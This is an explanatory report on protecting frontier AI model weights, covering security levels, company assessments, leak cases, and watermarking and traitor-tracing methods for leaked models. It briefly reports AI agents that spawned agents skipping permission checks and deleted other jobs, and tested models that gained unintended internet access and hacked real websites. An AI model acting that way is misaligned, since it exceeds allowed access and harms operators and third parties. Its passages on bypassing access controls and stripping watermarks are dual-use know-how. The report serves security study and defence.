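Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They are also unsure whether any encrypted link between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state. If none can, developers may be unable to train one model across several data centres, because carrying disks between sites is far slower than sending data by cable. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

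### The NIST draft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on its own guidance. In July 2026 it published a draft for public comment, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares AI data centres with the scientific supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance. The draft imposes no rules and covers only computing equipment. NIST plans to cover buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff separately.

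The comparison reveals practical obstacles to the measures above. AI data centres are so large that hardware fails daily or even hourly, and their size and speed make them harder to monitor for attacks. When several customers share the same machines, the customers, the model owner and the data centre operator all need protection from one another. Each server also has a small management computer that works below the operating system. A hacker who takes it over can alter how the server starts up without ordinary security software detecting the change.

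Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders because agents act on their own with access the company has given them. They note that data centres with high security needs can limit the speed of their gateways to the outside world, but also need fast gateways to bring in training data. A developer can ease this conflict by limiting only outgoing traffic, as both RAND and the SL5 Task Force propose.

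### What high security costs

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government should own them, because a company that spent so much on security would fall behind its competitors. The government could begin with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them.

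Lower security levels cost less but still need many specialists. At SL3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. At SL4, it suggests about 100 people, including at least ten with direct experience of attacks by capable states.

Chip designers have to include security features before manufacturing begins. A developer that asks for them after the chip is on sale is years too late, and spending more money cannot make up the delay. RAND likewise expects some SL5 measures to take years.

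Research would also become slower. Many common tools for finding faults in a model or studying how it works need full access to the weights, which SL3 does not allow. At SL4, changes to sensitive code wait a day for review, and the security team can veto a product. At SL5, engineers may have to leave a service broken because they cannot connect an outside device to repair it, and if they lose an encryption key, they lose the data permanently. There appear to be no public measurements of how much these measures would slow a developer down. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most.

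### Whether a determined state can be kept out

Some of RAND's experts believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Weights in a disconnected vault are fairly safe, but to use them, a developer has to decrypt them somewhere, write code that handles them, buy equipment from suppliers and employ people to maintain it all, and a state can attack any of these. The CIA and German intelligence, for example, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and got classified information from dozens of countries over several decades. To sabotage Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, attackers reportedly set up front companies so that a mechanic could carry in a USB stick.

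At the other extreme, some experts thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state. Nevo holds that no existing facility can make full use of frontier models while defending them against such a state. The definition of SL5 is also cautious, requiring only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by such states.

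Locks that a state can break may still make the theft too expensive. If a stolen model is worth $1 billion to a government, and stealing it costs the $1 billion that the SL5 standard assumes an attacker can spend, the government gains nothing even if the theft is certain to succeed. But much of that money pays for staff, secret software flaws and access to suppliers, which a state can use again. RAND warns that one more operation may therefore cost a state far less than the total.

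## How well have safeguards on real models held?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of someone breaking into a developer's servers and stealing a frontier model's weights. The two best-known leaks, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, came from copies that the developers had given to outsiders. This favours keeping weights in-house, but it is much weaker evidence that in-house security is strong, because a spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Security reviews that became public in December 2026 suggest that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably keep such an agency out.

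### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level designed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The rating came from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has looked closely at both companies' security, told the paper they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on protecting it, and thinks the government should require them to do more.

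Anthropic disputes this description of the assessments and says RAND made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report. Anthropic's objection has some merit, because an outsider cannot see how many employees can copy the weights or how fast data can leave the building. An outside assessor may give a company no credit for a control it has never described, but may also miss exceptions to a control it has described. The rating is therefore less certain, but not necessarily too low. "Just below SL3" is also vague, because it doesn't specify how many of the required measures a company lacks.

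Similar warnings go back years. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found weak defences against espionage. A former member of Anthropic's security team gave a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a slightly better assessment, placing frontier companies at roughly SL3, but also says that this level does not stop states.

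State hackers can defeat defences much stronger than SL3. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, suspected Chinese hackers used an AI-driven tool to break into US intelligence networks, reportedly including classified CIA and FBI systems.

### Anthropic's account of its own security

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten controls that protect the weights of its more capable models. A second edition in August lists the same ten, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog.

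| Control | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave | Make copying terabytes slow and easier to notice |
| Approval by a second employee | Stop one person, or one stolen account, from opening the weights alone |
| Only approved software on employees' devices | Block a hacker's tools |
| Physical security keys for logging in | Defeat fake login pages |
| Logins only from approved company devices | Make a stolen password useless on another computer |
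| Restrictions on cloud storage | Stop anyone from saving weights outside the protected area |
| A fresh login every hour for powerful accounts | Shorten the time a thief can use a stolen login |
| Separate networks for more and less sensitive work | Stop a hacker from moving between them |
| Central logs with automatic alerts | Reveal unusual activity |
| Sensitive commands only from approved network locations | Make stolen logins useless from a hacker's own computers |

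Many of the listed controls defend against an outsider who has stolen an employee's login. The main obstacles for an employee who is allowed to work with the weights are the second approver, the limits on data and storage, and the logs. The list doesn't include encryption while the model runs or a cap on the number of people with access, but Anthropic presents it as a selection of notable controls and may have others.

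It also gives no figures, although a limit on outgoing data can delay a thief for minutes or years, depending on how tight it is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in the August edition, without identifying the six, and a note on the two-person rule in February. Anthropic has good reason not to reveal weaknesses to thieves, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge how well the controls work.

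Anthropic is more open about which attackers it does not expect to stop. Its standard for these models is called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, and belongs to the company's own scale, not RAND's. ASL-3 is designed to protect weights against most criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example by recruiting an employee;
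- about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can develop new kinds of attack;
- "sophisticated insiders".

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is broader than it sounds, because Anthropic defines them by access rather than skill. The term covers any insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. These people are the best placed to steal the weights. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminals, so Anthropic's published target is lower than SL3 on this point. An assessor could therefore have rated the company slightly below SL3 from its own documents alone.

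The August edition adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic knows its own systems but presumably has no inside knowledge of its competitors', and the claim is convenient for a company that falls short itself. Still, the claim agrees with RAND's 2024 conclusion.

Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, and its models are becoming attractive to more capable thieves faster than its defences improve. Closing other ways to copy a model's abilities also gives thieves more reason to steal the weights. Faisal reports that the company says it is investing heavily in better security.

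The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that ASL-3 is no longer enough. Anthropic has an unreleased model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Stealing an unreleased model would give a thief an especially long lead.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable account of which attackers their security cannot stop. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but these recommendations don't show which level the company has reached.

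More is known about AI labs' precautions against spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for a team that looks for risks among its staff. The company warned in its IPO filing that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that foreign states might pressure employees after they join.

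These measures address bribery, blackmail and infiltration, which software alone cannot prevent. But they show only how much effort the companies are making. None of the companies appears to have published how many spies it has caught or how its vetting performs in tests.

### Three cases

Actual incidents are a more direct test of safeguards. In two of the three best-documented cases, people obtained a model's weights, while in the third they gained only the ability to use a model.

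| | LLaMA (2023) | Miqu (2024) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What got out | Weights | Weights, in compressed form | Use of the model |
| Likely or confirmed source | A recipient of Meta's research release | A customer's employee | Contractors at data-labelling firms |
| Did the developer publicly identify the source? | No | Yes, but not by name | Yes, but not by name |
| Publicly known penalty | None | None | None |
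| Could the developer cut off access? | No | No | Yes |

#### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four models for non-commercial research, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply, and Meta decided case by case who could download the weights. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them through the file-sharing system BitTorrent.

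Meta relied on vetting applicants and on the terms of its licence, neither of which could physically stop an approved researcher from passing on the files. Each new recipient makes such a scheme riskier, for the same reason that DRM on a popular film is likely to fail. If each recipient has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with 20 recipients (the number of people RAND would allow to copy weights at SL3) and above 99 per cent with 1,000.

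Meta asked websites to take down copies and download tools, but BitTorrent has no central copy to delete. By 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. Meta never publicly named the leaker, and there is no public sign that it had marked the copies to tell them apart. In June, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised the company's precautions in a letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The following month, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

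#### Miqu

In late January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral offered only through an online service. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, which the company had built on Llama 2. He added that the copy carried a watermark and that Mistral had compressed it by storing its weights less precisely.

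Mistral's access controls failed when it gave the customer the file, because it then depended on the customer to keep the weights secret. Mistral seems to have traced the leak quickly. But Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the employee, and a company with only a few early customers might have found the source by asking them.

Mistral announced no penalty for either the employee or the customer. Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files, and suggested only that the uploader might credit Mistral. The company could be lenient because it released a stronger model, Mistral Large, the next month. This leniency may have been good for Mistral's business, but it gave the employees of other customers little reason to fear being caught.

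#### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, giving them online access while keeping the weights. That month, a few contractors gained access without permission. They worked for data-labelling vendors, outside firms that Anthropic pays to have people write and rate training examples. They exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a secret code that lets a program send requests to a model, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work.

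Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get any weights or customer data.

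Anthropic's access controls and monitoring had both failed, but the company could still cut off the contractors' access, whereas Meta and Mistral could not do the same to people who had downloaded their models. Anthropic also had conversation logs to check for misuse. This is the strongest practical evidence here for structured access. However, Anthropic could not take back answers the contractors had already received. Thezvi doubts that anyone used those answers for biological weapons and worries more that someone could have used them for distillation.

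### Failures that went unnoticed

Another failure on the same platforms lasted much longer than the contractors' two weeks of access. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters blocked nothing in its contractors' conversations with its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have caught. Anyone looking for the suspicious conversations later would have had to go back to the full transcripts.

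When Anthropic did go back, it used another of its models to search the transcripts. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk, but most came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that it probably had more gaps of this kind than it had thought. It also conceded that, before April 2026, a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, which did their own vetting.

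In a separate incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging or automatically monitoring this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. According to the security blog's summary, staff discovered the agents only because of the deletions. A thief in the same position would have had no reason to delete anything, and so might have gone unnoticed.

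Thezvi gives another example of late detection. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when similar events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

These failures show that a safeguard can be off for months at a well-resourced company without anyone noticing, even when nobody is trying to hide the fault. None of them exposed weights. They do not show that Anthropic is more careless than its competitors, because Anthropic chose to disclose them and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

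### Thefts that would stay secret

LLaMA and Miqu came to light because someone published the files. A government that copied a model and ran it privately would leave no such evidence. How much the absence of a known theft should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. If P is someone's initial estimate of the chance that a theft has happened, and r is the chance that the public would have heard about it, the estimate after hearing nothing should be

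P(1 − r) ÷ (1 − Pr)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a theft has occurred. Hearing of no theft should lower that estimate to 9 per cent if nine in ten thefts become public, but only to 47 per cent if one in ten does.

For theft by a state, the lower chance of discovery seems more realistic. State hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for years, and developers do not always announce a breach. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The public learned of it more than a year later, from the New York Times. Weight files are so large that their theft is easier to notice than the theft of messages, but only if someone is watching the outgoing data.

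The record is more informative about thieves who want to share what they take. If someone posted a stolen copy of a leading closed model on a file-sharing site, people would notice within days, as they did with LLaMA and Miqu. No such copy of a current model appears to have surfaced.

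## Can a leaked copy of a model be traced to its source?

A developer that finds a leaked copy of its model can usually prove ownership. If it marked each copy beforehand, it can often tell which recipient's or server's copy leaked, but it cannot tell from the weights who took them. Researchers have tested these methods on models much smaller than frontier ones, and seldom against a thief who works hard to remove a mark.

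### Which model, which copy and which person

A developer that finds a suspicious model on a file-sharing site needs to know whether the model is its own, which copy it is, and who took that copy. Each question requires different evidence. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a paper on organisations that train a model together, distinguishes proving ownership from identifying a recipient. Identifying a recipient also requires a different identifier in each copy.

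Watermarks in a model's text are little help in tracing a leaked copy. The developer's software usually adds them as the model generates text, so a thief who runs the weights with other software gets unmarked text. A developer can train the model to produce the watermark without that software, but further training quickly weakens the watermark, according to a survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*.

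### Comparing models without a mark

Two models trained separately, even on the same data, end up with unrelated weights because each starts from random values. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) uses this fact to test whether one model descends from another.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which respond to different patterns in the text. Their order depends on the model's random initial weights, so unit 17 in one model would resemble unit 17 in a separately trained model only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their order. One test for copying pairs each unit in the suspect model with a similar unit in the original, then checks whether both units in each pair are in the same position. Even with ten units, the probability that all the positions match by chance is one in 3.6 million.

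Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and found all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, which its developers had copied from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens. The simple test fails if someone reorders a model's units, so Zhu and colleagues added a version that first works out which units correspond. This version doesn't give an exact probability, but it still recognised related models after the researchers had retrained entire layers from scratch.

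The simple test also confirmed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2. The result agrees with Mistral's account but could not have identified the leaker, because every copy of the model has the same ancestry.

A company that runs a stolen model as an online service does not reveal the weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) describes a way to test such a service by sending it prompts. A model memorizes texts from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones. The developer knows the order of its own model's training texts, so it can check whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the later ones. If the developer shuffled the texts at random, an unrelated model's predictions should not correlate with that order.

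Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of getting such a strong match by luck was about one in 100 million or less. The developer needs the probability the service assigns to each word, or enough answers to estimate it.

Neither test needs a mark, so a developer can use either one even if it never prepared for a leak. However, the tests can't tell apart identical copies of one model.

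### Secret questions and answers

A developer can also plant secret questions and answers in its model, like the passphrase Banerjee suggests. For example, it could teach the model to reply "walnut" when asked for the motto of an invented town. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the secret answer to any one question, its chance of getting three right is 1 in a billion. Teaching each copy different answers also lets the developer identify individual copies.

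A court might suspect the developer of faking the evidence, because every model gives some odd answers, and a developer could search a rival's model for a few and claim to have planted them. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) addresses this by choosing the answers with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that anyone can repeat but whose result nobody can control. The developer therefore cannot pick answers afterwards to match another company's model.

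Xu and colleagues distinguish odd strings of characters from natural-sounding questions. The odd strings are easier for the operator of a stolen model to notice and block.

### A signal spread over many weights

Brown and colleagues, whose compression study also covered defences, tested a forensic watermark that the owner reads from the weights themselves. The owner picks R weights at random in one layer and secretly gives each of them a plus or a minus sign. It then moves each weight up or down, according to its sign, by

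shift = 6σ ÷ √R

Here σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, which measures how widely they vary. If R is 10,000, each weight changes by 0.06σ, far too little to stand out.

To look for the mark, the owner multiplies each chosen weight by its secret sign and adds up the results. In an unmarked model, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The sum is typically within about σ√R of zero, which is 100σ in this example. In a marked model, all the shifts add to the sum, because multiplying a downward shift by its minus sign makes it positive. The 10,000 shifts come to 600σ, six times the usual random variation. For any R,

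signal ÷ noise = (R × 6σ/√R) ÷ (σ√R) = 6

The shifts add up in proportion to the number of weights, while the random variation in the sum grows only with the square root of that number. The owner can therefore detect shifts in the sum that are too small to detect in any single weight.

A sum of this many terms follows a bell curve, so an unmarked model has about a one in a billion chance of reaching six standard deviations. But the same random variation affects marked models, and half of them would fall short of six. The owner has to choose a threshold that balances false alarms against missed copies:

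| Threshold (standard deviations) | Chance that an unmarked model passes | Chance that a marked model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 2% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 16% |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 50% |

Repeated searches raise the risk of a false match. If the owner checks one file for 1,000 different marks with a threshold of five standard deviations, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 in 3,500.

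An owner who has kept the original weights can detect the signal much more reliably by first subtracting them from the suspect copy. This removes the natural variation of the weights, leaving only the noise from changes made after the leak. If those changes move each weight by about 0.1σ at random, the noise in the example falls from 100σ to 10σ, and the signal is 60 standard deviations above chance.

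### What the mark records and how long it lasts

A single pattern can show only whether a mark is present. To store a message, the owner can use a different pattern for each bit, adding it for a 1 and subtracting it for a 0. Brown and colleagues stored 128 bits, enough to record the exact time and the data centre or server that a copy came from. Calculating the mark took a chip only a tenth of a second, so a developer could mark every server's copy differently and renew the marks often. Investigators could then use the mark in a leaked copy to work out which server's records to examine, and for which dates.

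Further training changes the weights and can corrupt the message. Brown and colleagues reduced this risk by checking how a sample of training data would change the weights and adjusting the mark to avoid that direction. They also added spare bits that let a decoder correct a few errors. After training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole message.

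That is a mild test, since 1.2 million tokens is about as much text as ten novels. In the same study, the researchers used up to a billion tokens, roughly 800 times as many, to restore a model after compressing it. A thief who followed their method of theft would therefore change the weights much more than the watermark test did. The researchers marked only one layer, expecting others to behave similarly, and did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

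### A different mark for each recipient

A developer that licenses its weights to many companies needs a different mark in each copy to trace a leak, but retraining the model for each customer would be expensive. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) designed marks that a developer can assemble from ready-made parts.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This saves so much computation that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Customers can therefore run large models of this type on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor the weights.

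The marking scheme has four steps:

1. The developer gives each customer a code with 16 positions and four possible values at each, which allows about 4.3 billion codes.
2. It trains 64 adapters, which are small sets of changes to the weights, one for each value at each position.
3. To mark a copy, it adds the 16 adapters that spell out the customer's code.
4. To read a suspect copy, it enters a secret phrase for each position. The phrase makes the router pick one of four rarely used experts, and the choice reveals the value.

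For two of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, training the adapters took one to two hours on one chip. An ordinary desktop processor then marked each new copy in 0.6 to 3.2 seconds. The developer can also read a mark by subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights and seeing which adapters make up the difference. In an intact copy, this method gave a value above 0.9998 for every adapter that was present and 0.0001 for each one that was absent.

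Liu and colleagues tested five models with about 7 billion to 30 billion parameters:

| What the developer can examine | Result |
|---|---|
| The weights or the router's choices, in 50 copies of each model | Every position read correctly |
| The same, with up to 10,000 customers | Every copy matched to its customer |
| Only the text of the answers | 234 of 240 codes read in full |
| Only the probabilities of the first word of each answer | 239 of 240 codes read in full |

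Reading a mark from the text took 128 questions per copy. The unmarked models produced no false alarms.

The marks made some models worse. On average, marked models kept 96.9 per cent of their original accuracy, a loss Liu and colleagues call negligible. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite's reading comprehension score fell from 45.7 to 38.3 per cent, and Moonlight's programming score fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent. Other scores rose, so part of these drops may be due to chance. A customer whose model lost seven points would still have reason to complain, since the mark protects only the developer.

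### When recipients combine their copies

Giving each recipient a different mark creates a weakness. Two recipients who compare their copies can see where the weights differ, which reveals part of the marks. They can then combine the copies into a third that matches neither, for example by averaging the weights. This is called collusion, although one person can do it alone, such as a hacker who steals differently marked copies from two cloud companies.

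With simple serial numbers, colluders can even frame someone else. Suppose Alice's copy has the code 0110 and Bob's has 0011. The codes agree in the first and third positions, so Alice and Bob cannot find those parts of the mark. They can choose either value in the other two positions and produce 0111, which may be Carol's code.

*Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) improves a tracing scheme by the mathematician Gábor Tardos. Tardos's scheme relies on the marking assumption that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ. For each position, the owner secretly draws a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1. Each recipient's copy gets a 1 in that position with probability p, and otherwise a 0.

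When a pirated copy appears, the owner compares it with every recipient's code and awards points. Sharing a rare value with the pirated copy is stronger evidence of guilt than sharing a common one, so it earns more. If p is 0.1 and the pirated copy has a 1:

- a recipient with a 1 gains √(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 3 points;
- a recipient with a 0 loses √(0.1 ÷ 0.9) = ⅓ of a point.

An innocent recipient has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 3 points and a 90 per cent chance of losing a third of a point, for an average of zero. The colluders score higher on average because every value in the pirated copy came from at least one of them. The owner accuses anyone whose total passes a threshold.

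Larger groups need much longer codes. In a code with ℓ positions, an innocent recipient's total typically differs from zero by about √ℓ. A large group of colluders gains about 0.64 points per position between them, so each of c colluders ends up with about 0.64ℓ ÷ c. The colluder's total is therefore 0.64√ℓ ÷ c times the innocent person's random variation. If c doubles, ℓ has to become four times as large to keep the two equally easy to tell apart. The full formula is

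ℓ = d × c² × ln(n ÷ ε)

where n is the number of recipients, ε is the highest acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent, and d is a constant. As *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) recounts, a design from the late 1990s needed a length that grew with the fourth power of c. Tardos reduced this to the square and proved that no code can do better. His constant was 100. Laarhoven and de Weger cut it to 23.79, and to about 4.93 for very large groups.

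With 100 recipients and a 0.1 per cent risk of a false accusation, the codes need these lengths:

| Colluders | Tardos's original code | Laarhoven and de Weger's code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,600 bits | 1,100 bits |
| 5 | 28,800 bits | 6,800 bits |
| 10 | 115,000 bits | 27,400 bits |

The number of recipients matters much less. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 makes the code only 40 per cent longer.

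Even the shortest of these codes is far longer than Brown and colleagues' 128-bit message, but a large model has plenty of room. If each bit uses 10,000 weights, a 27,400-bit code uses 274 million, about one ten-thousandth of the weights in Kimi K3. Nobody appears to have tested a mark this long on a frontier model.

Liu and colleagues use Tardos's method to generate their codes but need only 16 positions, because they tested only colluders who average their copies. Averaging leaves extra evidence: if three of four colluders have the same adapter, it appears in the combined copy at three-quarters of its strength. With 100 customers, the scheme identified at least one colluder in groups of up to 30. With 10,000 customers, the limit was five, because more groups of customers would produce the same average. Using 192 adapters instead of 64 raised that limit to 20. When the evidence fits several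 groups equally well, the scheme identifies nobody.

Colluders can also combine copies by taking different layers from each. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of organisations that train a model together, found that putting a different mark in each copy was not enough to trace colluders reliably. Its own scheme was designed to account for averaging, and it also held up fairly well when colluders mixed layers.

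Developers that rely on secret questions have the same problem, because colluders can put a question to several copies and withhold any answer on which the copies disagree. *Hey, That's My Model!* addresses this by making every pair of copies share at least two secret questions. This takes at least N(N − 1) questions for N copies, or 90 for ten copies and 9,900 for a hundred. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) instead assigns questions to copies at random, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of N. With more than 2,048 questions, this method identified groups of three colluders almost perfectly.

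### Can a thief remove the mark?

A thief who changes the weights enough can destroy any identifying mark. A mark can still be useful if removing it would leave the model too degraded to be worth having, or would cost as much as training a similar one.

Marks survive ordinary use more easily than they survive an attack. Liu and colleagues' marks remained readable after fine-tuning and after compression that left the models usable. They also survived an attacker who understood the method but did not know the secret phrases. But each of these training runs used only about 600 examples. The researchers also assumed that the thief had little computing power, which is not true of a state, and that the unmarked original stayed secret. Xu and colleagues describe several methods for removing or suppressing marks without knowing what they are, so secrecy alone may not protect a mark.

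Distillation also tends to lose planted answers. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *T2S* that an image classifier trained to copy another learns the main task but may never learn the planted answers, which the original can store separately.

It is easier to stop a developer from tracing a leaked copy than from proving that it owns the model. If someone removes the mark that identifies a copy, Zhu and colleagues' test may still show that the model descends from the developer's, because the test depends on the weights as a whole. The developer could then demand that a website take the model down, but would no longer know whose copy had leaked.

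### What a mark cannot prove

A thief who breaks into the developer's own servers may take the master copy, which carries no customer's mark. Brown and colleagues' method can help because it also marks the copies on those servers. But if an engineer and an outside hacker copy the same server's files at the same time, their copies will carry identical marks.

A mark is also useless against a government that never lets outsiders examine or question the stolen model.

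When a customer's copy appears in public, the developer cannot tell from the mark whether the customer leaked it or was robbed. Liu and colleagues accept that a thief may get the weights by breaking into a product that contains them or by attacking a supplier, yet they describe the mark as identifying the customer who is responsible. If break-ins are three times as common as deliberate leaks among customers of this kind, the odds after a perfect match are still three to one that the customer was robbed, because the mark would be the same either way. The customer could also blame the developer, which has all the adapters and can make a copy with any customer's code in seconds.

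## Does the risk of being identified deter insiders, companies and states?

The risk of being identified probably deters many insiders and some companies, as long as they expect someone to notice the theft. It deters states much less reliably. Chinese hacking of American companies fell sharply after the United States indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, but the drop did not last, and nobody has shown that the indictments caused it.

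### The chance of being caught

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews decades of research on whether the threat of punishment prevents crime. He concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty. In the attacker's calculation, the expected punishment is a·S, the chance of punishment times the penalty, so doubling either has the same effect. For example, a 40 per cent chance of one year in prison and a 4 per cent chance of ten years both average out at about five months, but Nagin's evidence suggests that the first would prevent more crime.

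Tougher sentences have had little measurable effect on crime. In Florida, people face much harsher punishment once they turn 18 and enter the adult courts, but a detailed study found no significant drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either. Some penalty is still needed, though. In one experiment, the near-certain prospect of a short time in jail led many people to pay overdue court fines.

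The evidence for certainty is better, and some of it comes from sudden changes in policing that were not caused by changes in crime. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street robberies rose sharply. In a randomised experiment, doubling police patrols in the places with the most crime cut calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent.

But these studies are mostly about visible police officers, whose presence prevents crimes. Nagin found little strong evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others, and thinks better investigations probably do little to raise the risk of arrest. Fraud also increased less than robbery when the Danish police disappeared, and an engineer who secretly copies files is more like a fraudster than a street robber. For AI developers, Nagin's review therefore supports monitoring that employees know about, such as alerts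 and a second approver, more than a hidden mark that investigators read after a leak.

Nagin also notes that people who are arrested can lose their job, their social standing and their family's respect, whatever the sentence. Engineers at leading AI companies have well-paid careers to lose, so the risk of arrest may deter them even if courts are lenient. These losses matter less to someone who has already arranged a new career abroad.

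### The case of Linwei Ding

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how long it can take to catch an insider. Ding took documents about the computers that train AI models, not model weights. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This got past the software meant to stop confidential data from leaving. A few weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google.

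Google found out largely because Ding promoted his company in public. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that Google learned in late December 2023 that he had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Security staff then checked Google's video recordings and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on days when Ding was in China. Further uploads that December had also alarmed Google, according to NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets*.

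| Date | Event | Months since first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | First upload | 0 |
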